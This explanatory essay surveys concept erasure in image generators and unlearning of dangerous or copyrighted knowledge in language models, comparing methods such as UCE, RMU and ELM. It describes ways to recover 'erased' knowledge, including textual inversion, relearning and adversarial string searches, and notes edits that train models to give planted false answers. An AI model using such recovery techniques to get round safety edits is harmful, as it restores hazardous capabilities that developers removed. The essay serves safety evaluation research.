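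The network makes each prediction twice, once with the prompt $c$ and once with an empty prompt $\varnothing$. The software then exaggerates the difference:

$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon(\varnothing) + \omega\,[\epsilon(c) - \epsilon(\varnothing)]$$

The guidance scale $\omega$ is often 7.5. For example, if one number in the prediction were 2 for the empty prompt and 3 for "church", the software would use 2 + 7.5 × (3 − 2) = 9.5. The empty prompt produces a coherent picture on its own, so the image isn't blank when a word loses its influence.

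### Pushing away or naming a replacement

One family of methods trains the network to move away from the target. Jiang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Z-Erase*, adapt a rule from an older method, ESD, which gives the edited network this prediction to aim for:

$$\epsilon_{\text{new}}(c) \approx \epsilon(\varnothing) - \eta\,[\epsilon(c) - \epsilon(\varnothing)]$$

With $\eta = 1$, the edited network in the example should predict 1 for "church", which is as far below the empty prompt's prediction of 2 as the original prediction of 3 was above it. The rule doesn't specify what kind of picture this should produce.

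Software can also subtract a concept while the generator runs, without changing any weights, but it is hard to choose how strongly to subtract it. According to *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026), subtracting too weakly leaves unsafe content in the image, while subtracting too strongly suppresses harmless features and makes the image worse.

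The second family names an anchor $c^*$ and trains the edited network to treat the target as the original network treated the anchor:

$$\epsilon_{\text{new}}(c) \approx \epsilon(c^*)$$

Here the editor chooses the replacement, but many methods use the same generic replacement, such as "a photo" or the empty prompt, for every concept they erase.

Either kind of edit can break the generator. Jiang and colleagues applied older methods directly to Z-Image, a newer model that processes text and images with the same weights. Training those weights to suppress a word also damaged the model's ability to draw, and its pictures collapsed into noise. A nudity detector would presumably not flag such pictures. Restricting the changes to the processing of text tokens prevented the collapse.

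### Solving for the new weights

Unified Concept Editing, or UCE, is a widely used anchor method that needs no training. It edits the cross-attention layers, where the image network reads the prompt. In these layers, one table of weights turns each text vector into a key, which affects how much attention each part of the picture pays to the word. Another turns it into a value, which carries what the word contributes. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections*, write UCE's objective for such a table $W$, with original version $W_0$, as

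$$\min_W \sum_{i \in \text{erase}} \|Wc_i - W_0c_i^*\|^2 + \sum_{j \in \text{keep}} \|Wc_j - W_0c_j\|^2$$

The target term is $W_0c_i^*$, the output that the original weights gave for the anchor. The first sum asks the new weights to produce that output when they receive the erased concept. The second asks them to leave the other concepts alone. Because this is a least-squares problem, one formula gives the answer:

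$$W = \Big(\sum_i W_0c_i^*c_i^\top + \sum_j W_0c_jc_j^\top\Big)\Big(\sum_i c_ic_i^\top + \sum_j c_jc_j^\top\Big)^{-1}$$

The answer is a compromise. In a small invented example, each text vector has two numbers, and the original weights return it unchanged. The editor wants to turn "church" into "factory" while keeping "factory" and "chapel" as they are.

| Concept | Output before | Output after UCE |
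|---|---|---|
| Church (erase) | (1, 0) | (0.18, 0.82) |
| Factory (anchor, keep) | (0, 1) | (0.24, 0.76) |
| Chapel (keep) | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.30, 1.10) |

The church moves 82 percent of the way to the factory. The factory shifts slightly towards the church, and the chapel also moves because its vector overlaps with the church's.

The double-projection method of Zhang and colleagues forbids any change to the concepts on the keep list. It takes the part of the target's vector that no combination of kept concepts can reproduce, $Pc$, and makes the edit respond only to that part:

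$$\Delta W = W_0(c^* - c)\,\frac{(Pc)^\top}{\|Pc\|^2}$$

In the example, this would rule out any edit, because "factory" and "chapel" together cover both dimensions. Real text vectors have hundreds of dimensions, which leaves more room for edits. The other, optional projection builds the anchor from several safe concepts instead of one.

### A cassette player becomes a box

Zhang and colleagues compared the two methods using the same anchors. They used a classifier to check whether the erased object appeared in the new pictures, and whether nine other objects appeared in pictures that were supposed to show them.

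| Generator and edit | Still recognised: unedited | UCE | Double projections | Loss on other objects: UCE | Double projections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, cassette player to box | 78% | 12% | 2% | 20.8 points | 3.3 points |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, golf ball to sphere | 99% | 56% | 0% | 6.2 points | 5.4 points |
| FLUX, church to factory | 99% | 63% | 12% | 2.1 points | 0.3 points |

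UCE's figure for golf balls is high because its published code edits only the last token of a phrase. "Golf ball" effectively became "golf sphere", and the generator kept drawing golf balls. Likewise, editing "player" left "cassette" untouched. When Zhang and colleagues edited every token, UCE's recognition rate fell from 12 to 2 percent and its loss on other objects fell from 20.8 to 16.2 points. The paper reports this improvement for the golf ball, but the starting figures are those of the cassette player. Whichever object the results describe, much of UCE's failure to erase came from editing only the last token, while its damage to other objects mostly remained after the change.

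In the sample pictures, both methods kept the layout of the original image and drew something like a box where the cassette player had been. The double-projection version looked more like a box. For the church, double projection drew industrial buildings, while UCE drew buildings that still had features of a church.

However, nobody counted how many of the pictures showed boxes. A recognition rate of 2 percent means that the classifier no longer detected a cassette player in 98 percent of the pictures, which could contain boxes, radios or rubble.

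### Counting what the object became

Dziekan, Spurek and Malarz (2026) point out in *STAGE* that a forgetting score treats a concept as erased whatever takes its place. To count the replacements, they added a *redirect rate*, the share of outputs that an evaluator recognises as the anchor.

Dziekan and colleagues worked with TRELLIS, which makes three-dimensional objects from text. TRELLIS first builds a rough structure out of small cubes, then adds colour, material and fine detail. An edit has to target the right stage. When they tried to erase shapes by editing only the appearance stage, the combined score for forgetting and preservation was zero.

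STAGE starts from 120 pairs of prompts that differ only in the concept, such as a clock "crafted from wood" and the same clock "crafted from metal". The differences between their text vectors define a small set of directions, $D$. STAGE then changes each text vector $c$ to

$$T(c) = c + N D^\top c + n_0$$

The table $N$ and the constant $n_0$ come from a least-squares fit that moves "wood" onto "metal" and penalises any movement of "metal". An unrelated prompt changes only to the extent that it varies along $D$, apart from the effect of $n_0$, which the fit keeps small. The editor can build the whole correction into the attention weights.

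Dziekan and colleagues compared STAGE with UCE and with OCE, a method that rotates the outputs of the attention weights. A rotation keeps all distances the same, so it cannot bring "wood" to where "metal" is without moving "metal" away.

The test covered five shapes, five materials and five kinds of object, with 30 prompts for each. Two evaluators chose the best of five labels for every output. One worked from rendered views and the other usually worked from the object's 3D points. The forgetting score is 0 if they still recognise the erased concept every time and 1 if they recognise it no more often than chance, which is 20 percent. The redirect rate expected by chance is also 20 percent. The redirect rates in the table are averages of the two evaluators' rates.

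| Concepts | UCE: forgetting | UCE: redirected | OCE: forgetting | OCE: redirected | STAGE: forgetting | STAGE: redirected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes | 0.61 | 43% | 0.73 | 28% | 0.70 | 47% |
| Materials | 0.22 | 22% | 0.36 | 20% | 0.45 | 36% |
| Objects | 0.57 | 37% | 0.83 | 42% | 0.90 | 82% |
| Average | 0.47 | 34% | 0.64 | 30% | 0.68 | 55% |

OCE causes more forgetting than UCE but redirects the model to the anchor concept less often. The contrast is clearest for shapes, where OCE causes the most forgetting of the three methods but produces the anchor shape least often. Even STAGE produces the anchor shape less than half the time. For materials, UCE and OCE produce the anchor about as often as random labelling would.

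In one example, the edit was meant to turn chairs into teddy bears. STAGE produced a teddy bear from all seven random starting points. UCE and OCE mostly produced distorted objects (corruption) or unrelated ones (substitution), but every missing chair would still count as a success under a forgetting score.

The comparison probably favours STAGE somewhat, because its inventors adapted the other two methods from flat images to 3D and gave them no list of concepts to keep, though they tuned all three. STAGE also has a serious weakness in preserving the remaining objects. On a scale where 1 means no loss, it scored only 0.22 after erasing cats and 0.27 after erasing teddy bears. The paper's headline score still combines only forgetting and preservation, so the redirect rate doesn't affect the ranking.

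### Red birds and blue chairs

Testing one prompt per concept misses a lot. In *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025) described each of 79 everyday objects in 64 ways, from "car" to "small red wooden car". They applied six erasure methods to Stable Diffusion and generated four pictures for each of the 5,056 prompts.

After an object was erased, its name and variants still produced it in 23 to 34 percent of cases, depending on the method, compared with 93 percent before the edit. For example, the generator could still draw a red bird after "bird" was erased. Its success with objects it was supposed to keep fell from 92 percent to between 53 and 67 percent. With every method, erasing "blue couch" also left the generator unable to draw a blue chair. UCE was best at keeping other objects, and RECE, which applies UCE-like edits repeatedly, was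 best at erasing.

Broad categories were even harder to erase. After the researchers erased "vehicle", prompts for particular vehicles still produced vehicles in 92 to 95 percent of cases. This isn't very surprising, since the method edits the vector for the word "vehicle" and "bicycle" has its own vector. The result counts as a failure if the developer wanted the model to stop generating vehicles altogether, rather than just in response to that word.

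Parts of an erased concept can also turn up elsewhere in the picture. In one example, Saha and colleagues erased the concept of a bench and then asked for a wooden bench and a bird. The bench disappeared, but the bird was made of wood. The second object in such prompts wrongly took on the first object's attribute in 35 percent of pictures before erasure and in 52 to 61 percent afterwards.

These losses are much larger than those Zhang and colleagues reported. In their tests on Stable Diffusion, other objects lost an average of 6.7 percentage points with UCE, compared with about 25 here. Zhang and colleagues used nine fairly distinct objects, while the larger test included many close relatives of each target, which were damaged most. A developer who checks only a few distinct objects will probably underestimate the side effects.

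Erasing the variants as well can help, especially when they are erased one at a time. When Saha and colleagues erased "teddy bear" and all 63 of its variants together, the generator still drew bear-like toys. When they erased the variants one after another, the generator did not draw a teddy bear with any of the erasure methods.

### A blocked route or a lost ability

If the prompt "red bird" still produces a bird after the erasure, this suggests that the generator can still draw birds and has only stopped responding to the plain word. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways an erasure can work. In *guidance-based avoidance*, which corresponds to suppression, the prompt no longer leads to the concept, although the generator could still draw it. In *destruction-based removal*, which comes closer to actual removal, the prompt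 still leads to the concept, but the generator can no longer draw it.

The researchers tested seven erasure methods on ten objects and three art styles, looking for ways around each edit. They used textual inversion, which searches for an artificial text vector that brings the concept back. They added extra noise during generation so that the process could reach images it would not normally produce. They also ran the first 10 of 50 steps on the unedited generator and the rest on the edited one.

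The table covers five of the methods. Gradient ascent trains the network to make the concept less likely. The task-vector method trains it to draw the concept more often, then applies the opposite change to the weights. STEREO searches for prompts that bring the concept back and erases those too. Each figure is the percentage of pictures in which a classifier found the concept.

| Test | UCE | ESD, attention layers only | Gradient ascent | Task vector | STEREO |
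|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 4.4 | 3.6 | 0.6 | 2.2 | 0.0 |
| Textual inversion | 71.2 | 65.9 | 0.6 | 6.2 | 6.3 |
| Extra noise | 21.9 | 30.7 | 2.7 | 11.0 | 1.1 |
| Finish after 10 steps | 62.1 | 54.8 | 3.2 | 6.1 | 21.2 |
| Unrelated concepts, ordinary prompt | 75.0 | 71.3 | 52.2 | 60.4 | 52.8 |

All five methods seem to work when tested with ordinary prompts. After UCE and ESD, however, textual inversion recovers the concept in about two thirds of pictures or more, so those edits mostly kept ordinary prompts from reaching the concept rather than removing it. Gradient ascent leaves very little to recover, but it also does the most damage to unrelated concepts.

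No single test is enough to show that a concept has been erased. STEREO resists textual inversion fairly well, but the concept returns in 21 percent of pictures when the model is given half-finished ones to complete. Half-finished pictures already contain some trace of the target, so completing one is weaker evidence of stored knowledge than drawing the target from scratch. The task-vector method also resists textual inversion, but when the researchers covered part of Van Gogh's *Starry Night* and asked the generator to fill the gap, it painted a recognisable piece of the original. In one case, extra noise brought back a church after two searches for a suitable input had failed.

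The two mechanisms should also produce different pictures. If the prompt still guides the generator towards a concept it can no longer draw, it should draw a nearby concept instead. The pictures should vary, as they do with an empty prompt, if the prompt no longer guides it towards anything in particular. Lu and colleagues tracked each concept as they strengthened the edit and found roughly this pattern. Gradient ascent and the task vector often settled on one consistent substitute, while ESD produced a mixture.

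The consistent substitute resembles the second-choice answer that a language model gives after an edit deletes its top answer. But a consistent picture doesn't prove that the concept was destroyed, because anchor methods are designed to produce one. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that some methods don't fit neatly into either category.

### Choosing an anchor

An anchor affects how the generator draws other concepts as well as the erased one. In *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025) tested this with 25 concepts in five groups, such as dogs, vehicles and musical instruments. In each group, they erased one concept repeatedly, using a different anchor each time, and measured how well the generator still drew everything else.

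| Type of anchor | Example for a garbage truck | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Synonym | Waste collection vehicle | Least damage elsewhere, but the weakest erasure |
| Close relative | Moving van | Best preservation among anchors that erased the target |
| Unrelated concept or empty prompt | French horn, or no text | More damage to related concepts |

Turning a garbage truck into a moving van requires only a small change to the weights, because the generator already treats the two alike. With every type of anchor, erasure mainly damaged related concepts. The exceptions were bell cotes (small bell towers) and oboes, which got worse whatever Bui and colleagues erased. The unedited generator already drew both badly, so weakly learned concepts may need separate checks.

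Bui and colleagues turned this into a method, AGE, that searches for a related anchor automatically. In the later comparison by Zhang and colleagues, AGE left 9.6 percent of erased objects recognisable and lowered the score for other objects by 5.6 points. UCE, with anchors suggested by a chatbot, left 7.8 percent recognisable and lowered the score for other objects by 6.7 points. The chatbot's anchors included a cucumber for a tench, which is a fish. The methods differ in other ways too, but an automatically chosen related anchor was evidently not a large improvement.

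The anchor that does the least damage to other concepts may not suit the purpose of the erasure. A moving van is a reasonable substitute for a garbage truck, but the closest match to one living artist's style may be another living artist's style, and the closest match to a private person's face is likely to be somebody else's face. In such cases a broader anchor, such as "a painting" or "a person", is safer even if it does more damage to other concepts.

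Some aims need no particular replacement. A developer who wants to stop a generator from producing nudity usually cares only that the picture contains none and otherwise follows the prompt. *RASteer* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) steers activations away from nudity without an anchor. On a standard set of risky prompts, this reduced the number of exposed body parts a detector found from 612 to 13, compared with 130 for UCE. *ActErase* (Sun, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) instead replaces the relevant activations with ones recorded from an unrelated prompt, and reduced the count from 665 to 6 on a slightly different generator. Both approaches can evidently work for this aim, although these counts don't show what the generator drew instead.

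Unwanted substitutions can happen even without an anchor. When Wu and colleagues erased the video-game character Sonic by ordinary steering, the generator also turned Snoopy, whom they wanted to keep, into an ordinary dog. The direction for Sonic evidently contained something the two characters share. MidSteer avoids a similar problem by specifying both the original concept and its replacement. It turned horses into motorcycles without altering existing motorcycles. RASteer reduces the part of the direction that overlaps with characters on a keep list.

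A fixed anchor is also the wrong choice if the aim is to match a reference model that was never trained on the concept. Lu and colleagues note that a diffusion model given a meaningless string of letters still produces a coherent picture. A generator never trained on churches would presumably treat the word "church" in much the same way, or rely on the rest of the prompt, rather than draw a factory every time.

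## Making a language model unlearn a body of knowledge

Anyone who wants a language model to unlearn a book, or a whole subject such as the engineering of dangerous viruses, has to decide what the model should write when a user asks about it. A fact-editing method replaces one old answer with a new one, but a body of knowledge can come up in thousands of questions. Some of the best-known unlearning methods don't specify an answer to any of them.

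### What an unlearned model should say

In TOFU, a common test of unlearning, researchers train a model on questions and answers about invented authors and then try to make it forget some of them. One author's father is a florist and the mother is a game developer. If a user asks what the father does, an editor could want any of these replies from the unlearned model:

| Target | Invented reply |
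|---|---|
| Match the reference model | "He is a teacher." (a guess) |
| Refuse | "I can't answer questions about this person." |
| Admit ignorance | "I don't know." |
| Stay generic | "He works to support his family." |
| Give a false answer | "He is an actor." |

A single reply can look the same whether the model is guessing or giving a planted false answer. Over many replies, a reference model spreads its guesses across many occupations and only occasionally says "florist", while a model trained on one false answer keeps repeating it. According to *SoK*, false answers sound natural and help hide the traces of unlearning, but they also mislead the user. A refusal doesn't mislead the user, but it reveals that someone singled out this author.

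Yoon and colleagues, who want to reserve the word "unlearning" for matching the reference model, also argue that a model can meet the other targets and still keep what it gained from the data. Suppose a company trains a model on mathematical solutions it had no right to use, then makes the model fail on the questions in that collection. The model may still be better at other hard problems because of those solutions. To match the reference model, it would have to lose that extra skill too, unless it would have acquired the skill anyway.

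*We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) defines "unlearning" differently from Yoon and colleagues. Let $D$ be all the training data, $S$ the examples submitted for deletion, and $S^{\text{full}}$ every example in $D$ of the same concept or behaviour. What Yoon and colleagues call unlearning, the paper calls "untraining", which aims to match a model trained on $D$ without $S$. It uses "unlearning" for the aim of matching a model trained on $D$ without $S^{\text{full}}$.

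A newspaper may ask a company to remove its report on an election from a model, even though a hundred other papers covered the same election. The model should still be able to name the winner, because it would have learned that from the other papers. A laboratory that supplies three sample documents about a weapon wants to remove the model's knowledge of the weapon, including anything it learned from other documents. A method that removes only the influence of the supplied documents will therefore fail at the laboratory's task.

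It may be impossible to list every example of a concept, as Triantafillou and colleagues acknowledge, so researchers who work on dangerous knowledge use a substitute for the reference model. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) is a set of four-option multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and the usual goal is to lower the model's score to the 25 percent it would get by guessing. This measures how well an edit suppresses an ability, but a model trained without any dangerous documents might well score above 25 percent by reasoning from ordinary biology.

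*SoK* defends suppression as the more practical aim. It argues that many products need only a model that doesn't reproduce the target under expected use, but that data protection law may require more.

### Three objectives and what they leave open

*Gradient ascent* trains the model to make the unwanted text less likely. It minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}} = \mathbb{E}\,[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)]$$

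where $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability the model gives to the unwanted answer $y$ after the question $x$. No other answer appears in the formula, so the probability goes wherever the model's earlier training and the shared weights happen to send it. The formula also has no natural end point. Lowering a probability from 0.1 to 0.001 takes its logarithm from −2.3 to −6.9, and there is always a lower value to reach. *SoK* adds that the method pushes down harmless words such as "the author of" just as it pushes down the name that follows them.

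Several variants try to limit the damage. Most also train on a second set of texts, the retain set, to preserve the model's other knowledge. Negative preference optimisation slows the process down. The inverted hinge loss lowers the probability of the target token and raises that of its closest competitor, so by design it replaces the target with another token.

*Representation misdirection for unlearning*, or RMU, works on activations instead of answers. It minimises

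$$\|h(x_f) - cu\|^2 + \alpha\,\|h(x_r) - h_0(x_r)\|^2$$

Here $h(x_f)$ is the edited model's activation at a chosen layer for a text to forget, and $u$ is a random unit vector, scaled up by $c$. The second part keeps the activations for retained texts, $h(x_r)$, close to their original values, $h_0(x_r)$. The vector $cu$ doesn't represent any answer. Later layers receive it where they used to receive a representation of the subject, and nobody has specified what output they should produce from it.

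The random vector has to stay the same throughout training. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) tested this with a related method on Zephyr-7B, a small chat model. With one fixed vector, the WMDP score fell from 54.4 to 26.5 percent. With a new vector at every step, the model failed to unlearn because updates in different directions cancelled each other out.

Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk (2026), in *Forget What Comes Next*, point out a side effect of sending everything to one place. If the activations for the florist and the game developer both reach $cu$, later layers can't tell the parents apart, so the model must answer both questions alike. Their own method, PINT, only requires the final activation to reveal nothing about the next token of the forgotten text. They measure this with a statistic called HSIC, which is zero exactly when the two are independent, and prove that

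$$\text{EM} - \text{EM}_\perp \le C\sqrt{\text{HSIC}}$$

EM is the share of tokens in the forgotten text that the model predicts correctly, and $\text{EM}_\perp$ is the share it would get right by guessing, about 0.01 on TOFU. The factor $C$ is small when similar activations lead to the same prediction. Under this objective, the parents can keep separate occupations, such as actor and literature professor. These occupations are substitutions, since the objective doesn't choose them. The bound covers only word-for-word prediction from the last layer, so earlier layers may still store the facts.

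*Erasure of Language Memory*, or ELM, does specify what should come next. Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues (2024), in *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models*, had the original model read each text after two different introductions. One presents the writer as an expert on the subject ($c_-$) and the other as a novice ($c_+$). The edited model should then match this distribution:

$$P_{\text{erased}}(x_t) \propto P(x_t)\left(\frac{P(x_t \mid c_+)}{P(x_t \mid c_-)}\right)^{\eta}$$

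All the probabilities also depend on the text so far, which the formula leaves out. Suppose the text is "Harry Potter's school is called" and $\eta$ is 1.

| Next word | Original | As an expert | As a novice | ELM's target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hogwarts | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| Eton | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| anything else | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.09 |

An expert is four times as likely as a novice to write "Hogwarts", so the formula divides the word's original probability by four before rescaling. "Eton" becomes more probable because a novice would guess it. The target resembles a reference model's prediction, but it comes from the original model's estimate of what a novice would write, so nobody has to train a second model from scratch.

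This was not enough to make small models produce readable text, so Gandikota and colleagues also had the model generate continuations under the modified probabilities and trained it on them. They started these continuations with a statement that the subject is harmful and a suggestion to discuss something more enjoyable. ELM therefore combines two targets, a novice's answer and a change of subject.

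### Forgetting, fluency and side effects

The table compares ELM with RMU on two models. General knowledge is the score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. The last column shows how improbable the edited model's text about the erased subjects is, as scored by another language model. Lower scores usually mean more fluent text.

| Model and method | Dangerous biology | Cybersecurity | General knowledge | Improbability of text |
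|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, unedited | 64.4% | 44.3% | 58.5% | 6.0 |
| Zephyr-7B, RMU | 30.5% | 27.3% | 57.5% | 24.8 |
| Zephyr-7B, ELM | 29.7% | 27.2% | 56.6% | 10.9 |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct, unedited | 71.3% | 46.7% | 63.7% | 3.6 |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct, RMU | 46.2% | 31.9% | 56.5% | 3.0 |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct, ELM | 32.2% | 27.2% | 61.6% | 7.4 |

On Zephyr, the methods remove the targeted knowledge about equally well, but ELM leaves the model much more fluent. On Llama, ELM removes more of the targeted knowledge and preserves more general knowledge, but the edited model's text scores worse for fluency than RMU's. The fluency measure isn't very reliable, because repetitive text can score well on it. On the base version of Llama3-8B, all three edited models scored better than the unedited one. Gandikota and colleagues also had to tune RMU for Llama themselves, while for Zephyr they used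 a version that RMU's inventors had published.

Their comparison doesn't include gradient ascent. *SoK* describes that method as very sensitive to its settings and liable to damage the model's other abilities.

When Gandikota and colleagues left out the fluency training on Zephyr, the biology score was slightly lower, at 27.6 percent, but the improbability of the text rose to 29.8 and the model wrote gibberish about the erased subject. Without the training on retained texts, general knowledge fell to 23.6 percent, about chance. Larger models didn't need the fluency training. The improbability of Llama3-70B's text was 4.3 without it and 4.8 with it.

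The edited Zephyr can write fluently and still answer poorly. When the researchers asked it which pathogen causes abscesses and can return after treatment, it wrote a first-person reflection on herpes and Alcoholics Anonymous. When they asked about cloning viruses, it listed motivational quotations, each with a doubtful attribution. In both cases the model substituted other content for an answer, although the researchers partly intended it to change the topic.

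The strength setting may explain some of the rambling. In these experiments $\eta$ was 500, not 1. At that value, a word that a novice is just 10 percent more likely to use than an expert has its weight multiplied by about $5 \times 10^{20}$, so the original probabilities hardly matter. Gandikota and colleagues also suspect that the modification is sometimes too aggressive.

Later tests found more damage to neighbouring subjects. *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues, 2025) erased concepts such as Harry Potter and guns from Gemma 2 2B. It compared ELM and RMU with two fact editors and its own method, PISCES. The table gives each score as a percentage of the unedited model's.

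| Method | Erased concept | Similar subjects | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 16.1 | 38.0 | 56.9 |
| AlphaEdit | 24.5 | 40.1 | 57.0 |
| ELM | 15.0 | 53.9 | 89.3 |
| RMU | 21.8 | 77.2 | 92.3 |
| PISCES | 14.3 | 84.1 | 97.2 |

ELM lost nearly half of its accuracy on similar subjects, such as other fantasy novels, but only about a tenth on general knowledge. An evaluator who tested only general knowledge would miss most of the damage.

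PISCES edits the model's weights directly, without training. It uses a sparse autoencoder to express the vectors stored in the feed-forward layers as sums of features, and looks for features that promote words belonging to the concept. It then sets those features to negative values and writes the edited vectors back into the model. This gives precise control over what is removed, but it doesn't specify a replacement either.

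PISCES's low score on the erased concept comes from questions that the model answers in its own words. A later study, *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (Suslik, Shafran and Geva, 2026), left PISCES out of its main comparison because PISCES did poorly on multiple-choice questions. A model can evidently lose the ability to write an answer and still recognise it in a list.

### Training the knowledge back in

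A recovery test is an attempt to get the old answer out of an edited model. If the test recovers the answer without supplying it, the model must still have stored it, so the edit only suppressed the answer. The answer may be gone if the test fails, but a different test might still recover it.

ELM shows why a failed attempt to recover erased knowledge proves little. Gandikota and colleagues used a program to search for strings of characters that would make a model discuss the erased subject. The search worked on the original model within 200 steps but still had not worked on the edited one after 5,000. But when they trained the edited model on the texts it was supposed to forget, its biology score rose from 29.7 to 42.2 percent. Some of this gain may be new learning, since the texts cover the same subject as the questions. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found a much larger recovery in Gemma, where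 further training brought accuracy back to 85.4 percent of its original level after ELM and 79.4 percent after RMU.

Suslik and colleagues suspected that part of the knowledge survives in a place that most methods don't edit. Before a language model does anything else, it looks up a stored vector for each token, the *embedding*. The embedding of "Hogwarts" may already contain a good deal about Harry Potter. Their method, EMBER, breaks the embeddings down into features $z_i$ that small groups of tokens share, picks out the set $F$ that belongs to the concept, and subtracts it:

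$$e_t' = e_t - \delta \sum_{i \in F} Y_{i,t}\, z_i$$

Here $e_t$ is the embedding of token $t$, $Y_{i,t}$ is the amount of feature $i$ in it, and $\delta$ sets the strength of the edit. The embedding of "Harry" loses what it shares with "Hogwarts" and keeps the rest, so the edited Gemma model could still answer a question about Prince Harry. EMBER changes the embeddings of at most 0.14 percent of the vocabulary for each concept.

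Suslik and colleagues combined EMBER with methods that edit other parts of the model. These included RMU, CRISP, which trains the model to suppress features of the concept, and SNMF, which removes directions from the feed-forward weights. They tested 18 concepts, training each edited model on a few paragraphs about the erased concept and asking it four-option questions before and after this training. The unedited Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered 84.4 percent of the questions correctly.

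| Method on Llama | After erasure | After relearning |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 22.8% | 70% |
| RMU with EMBER | 22.2% | 47% |
| CRISP | 36.9% | 76% |
| CRISP with EMBER | 26.9% | 52% |
| SNMF with EMBER | 29.1% | 35% |

Before relearning, RMU scores at chance with or without EMBER. After relearning, the two versions differ by 23 points, so the first test did not detect a large difference in how much knowledge remained in the models. This gap is good evidence that embeddings matter for recovery, but it doesn't show that the combined methods delete the concept. Even the best one ends up ten points above chance, and EMBER edits only English tokens. On questions with free-form answers, adding EMBER to RMU raised accuracy on the erased concept from 4.2 to 8.1 percent.

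The study also recorded what the edited models wrote instead. After Valentine's Day was erased, Llama still described the scent of a rose correctly. But it defined romance as a style of music (substitution), and when asked for a romantic film, it repeated words in a loop (corruption). Incoherent answers were most common for tokens that rarely occur outside the erased concept. The same pattern appeared with methods that don't change embeddings, so EMBER isn't the only cause.

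### Looking for what remains

Other tests examine the model's internals instead of retraining it. *SoK* describes an experiment on gradient ascent that compared activations for three groups of TOFU authors: those the model had to forget, those it should keep, and those it had never seen. In a reference model, activations for the forgotten authors would resemble those for the unseen ones. In the edited model, the unseen authors stayed close to the retained ones while the forgotten authors formed a distant group, so the model still distinguished them from authors it had never seen. Placing a question about a forgotten author next to an ordinary question also made the ordinary answer worse. The training seems to have taught the model to perform badly whenever a forgotten author is mentioned.

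Mahmood, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2026), in *Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures*, trained nine models to refuse questions about particular subjects, then measured how much probability each model gave to the subject's name at the start of its reply. An edited Llama with 3 billion weights and a DeepSeek with 8 billion never wrote the name, yet scored 3.06 and 6.19 on this measure, far above the limit of 1 that the researchers set for true erasure. A low score doesn't establish that the knowledge has gone either, since a small Qwen model scored only 0.028 but wrote the name in 6.67 percent of its replies.

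Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Suppression or Deletion*, tried to restore the missing information directly. They worked with image classifiers, not language models. After an edit to make a classifier forget birds, for example, they found the features linked to birds in a middle layer and changed each one to

$$\hat h = h_{\text{edited}} + 10\,(h_{\text{original}} - h_{\text{edited}})$$

Jang and colleagues tested 12 unlearning methods on a classifier. Six reduced its accuracy on birds to zero, but accuracy rose above 85 percent when the researchers restored the features in the deepest layer tested. For two of the six, it returned to 100 percent. With EU-K, a method that resets some of the layers, accuracy stayed at zero throughout. The researchers conclude that most methods suppress the class and that EU-K deletes it.

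I would be wary of both halves of that conclusion.

The formula copies features from the original model and amplifies them, so a feature with strength 2 in the original and 1 in the edited model ends up at 11. The test may therefore add the knowledge it is meant to detect. One of the six methods was retraining without any bird pictures, and the test recovered the ability to recognize birds there too. Jang and colleagues attribute this to the classifier's earlier training on a large general image collection, which is plausible. Running the test on a classifier never trained on bird pictures at any stage would settle whether they are right. In EU-K, the reset layers may not use the restored features as the original layers did.

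*SoK* reports the same problem with attacks on language models that search for artificial input vectors. These attacks can make a model write facts it has never seen. A recovery test therefore needs a control showing that the same procedure fails on a model that never had the knowledge.

A model can also recover an unlearned fact by reasoning from related ones. Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, give the example of a model that no longer states that Mount Fuji is a volcano but retains the facts that the mountain has a crater at its summit and that volcanic activity forms craters. They tested edited models on such related facts, kept the ones the models gave with confidence, and used a stronger model to judge whether the target followed from them. They found that the usual tests overstate forgetting. Whether this counts as failure again depends on the target. A reference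 model that had never read that Mount Fuji is a volcano could infer it in the same way, but a developer who wants to keep a dangerous recipe from users can't accept a model that can infer the recipe.

### Erased facts that return after later edits

Deletion requests arrive one after another, so a model that has forgotten one thing will often be edited again. In *Forgetting Is Not a Fix*, Schessl (2026) removed facts in sequence from three small models with a published method called AI Engram. The table shows results for the first fact, that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, in the smallest model, Qwen2-0.5B. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct answer, averaged over the answer's tokens, and the last column converts it back into a typical probability per token.

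| Stage | Loss (nats) | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Before any edit | 0.05 | 95% |
| After removing the Eiffel Tower fact | 8.91 | 0.01% |
| After also removing a fact about the Colosseum | 5.21 | 0.5% |
| After also removing a fact about insulin | 4.85 | 0.8% |

The two later edits made the correct answer almost 60 times as likely as it had been just after its removal, though neither edit concerned the Eiffel Tower. The answer was still very unlikely, so a user asking the question would probably not have seen it. In Qwen3-0.6B the loss fell from 13.20 to 9.88. In TinyLlama it barely changed, but that model had hardly learned the fact before the removal.

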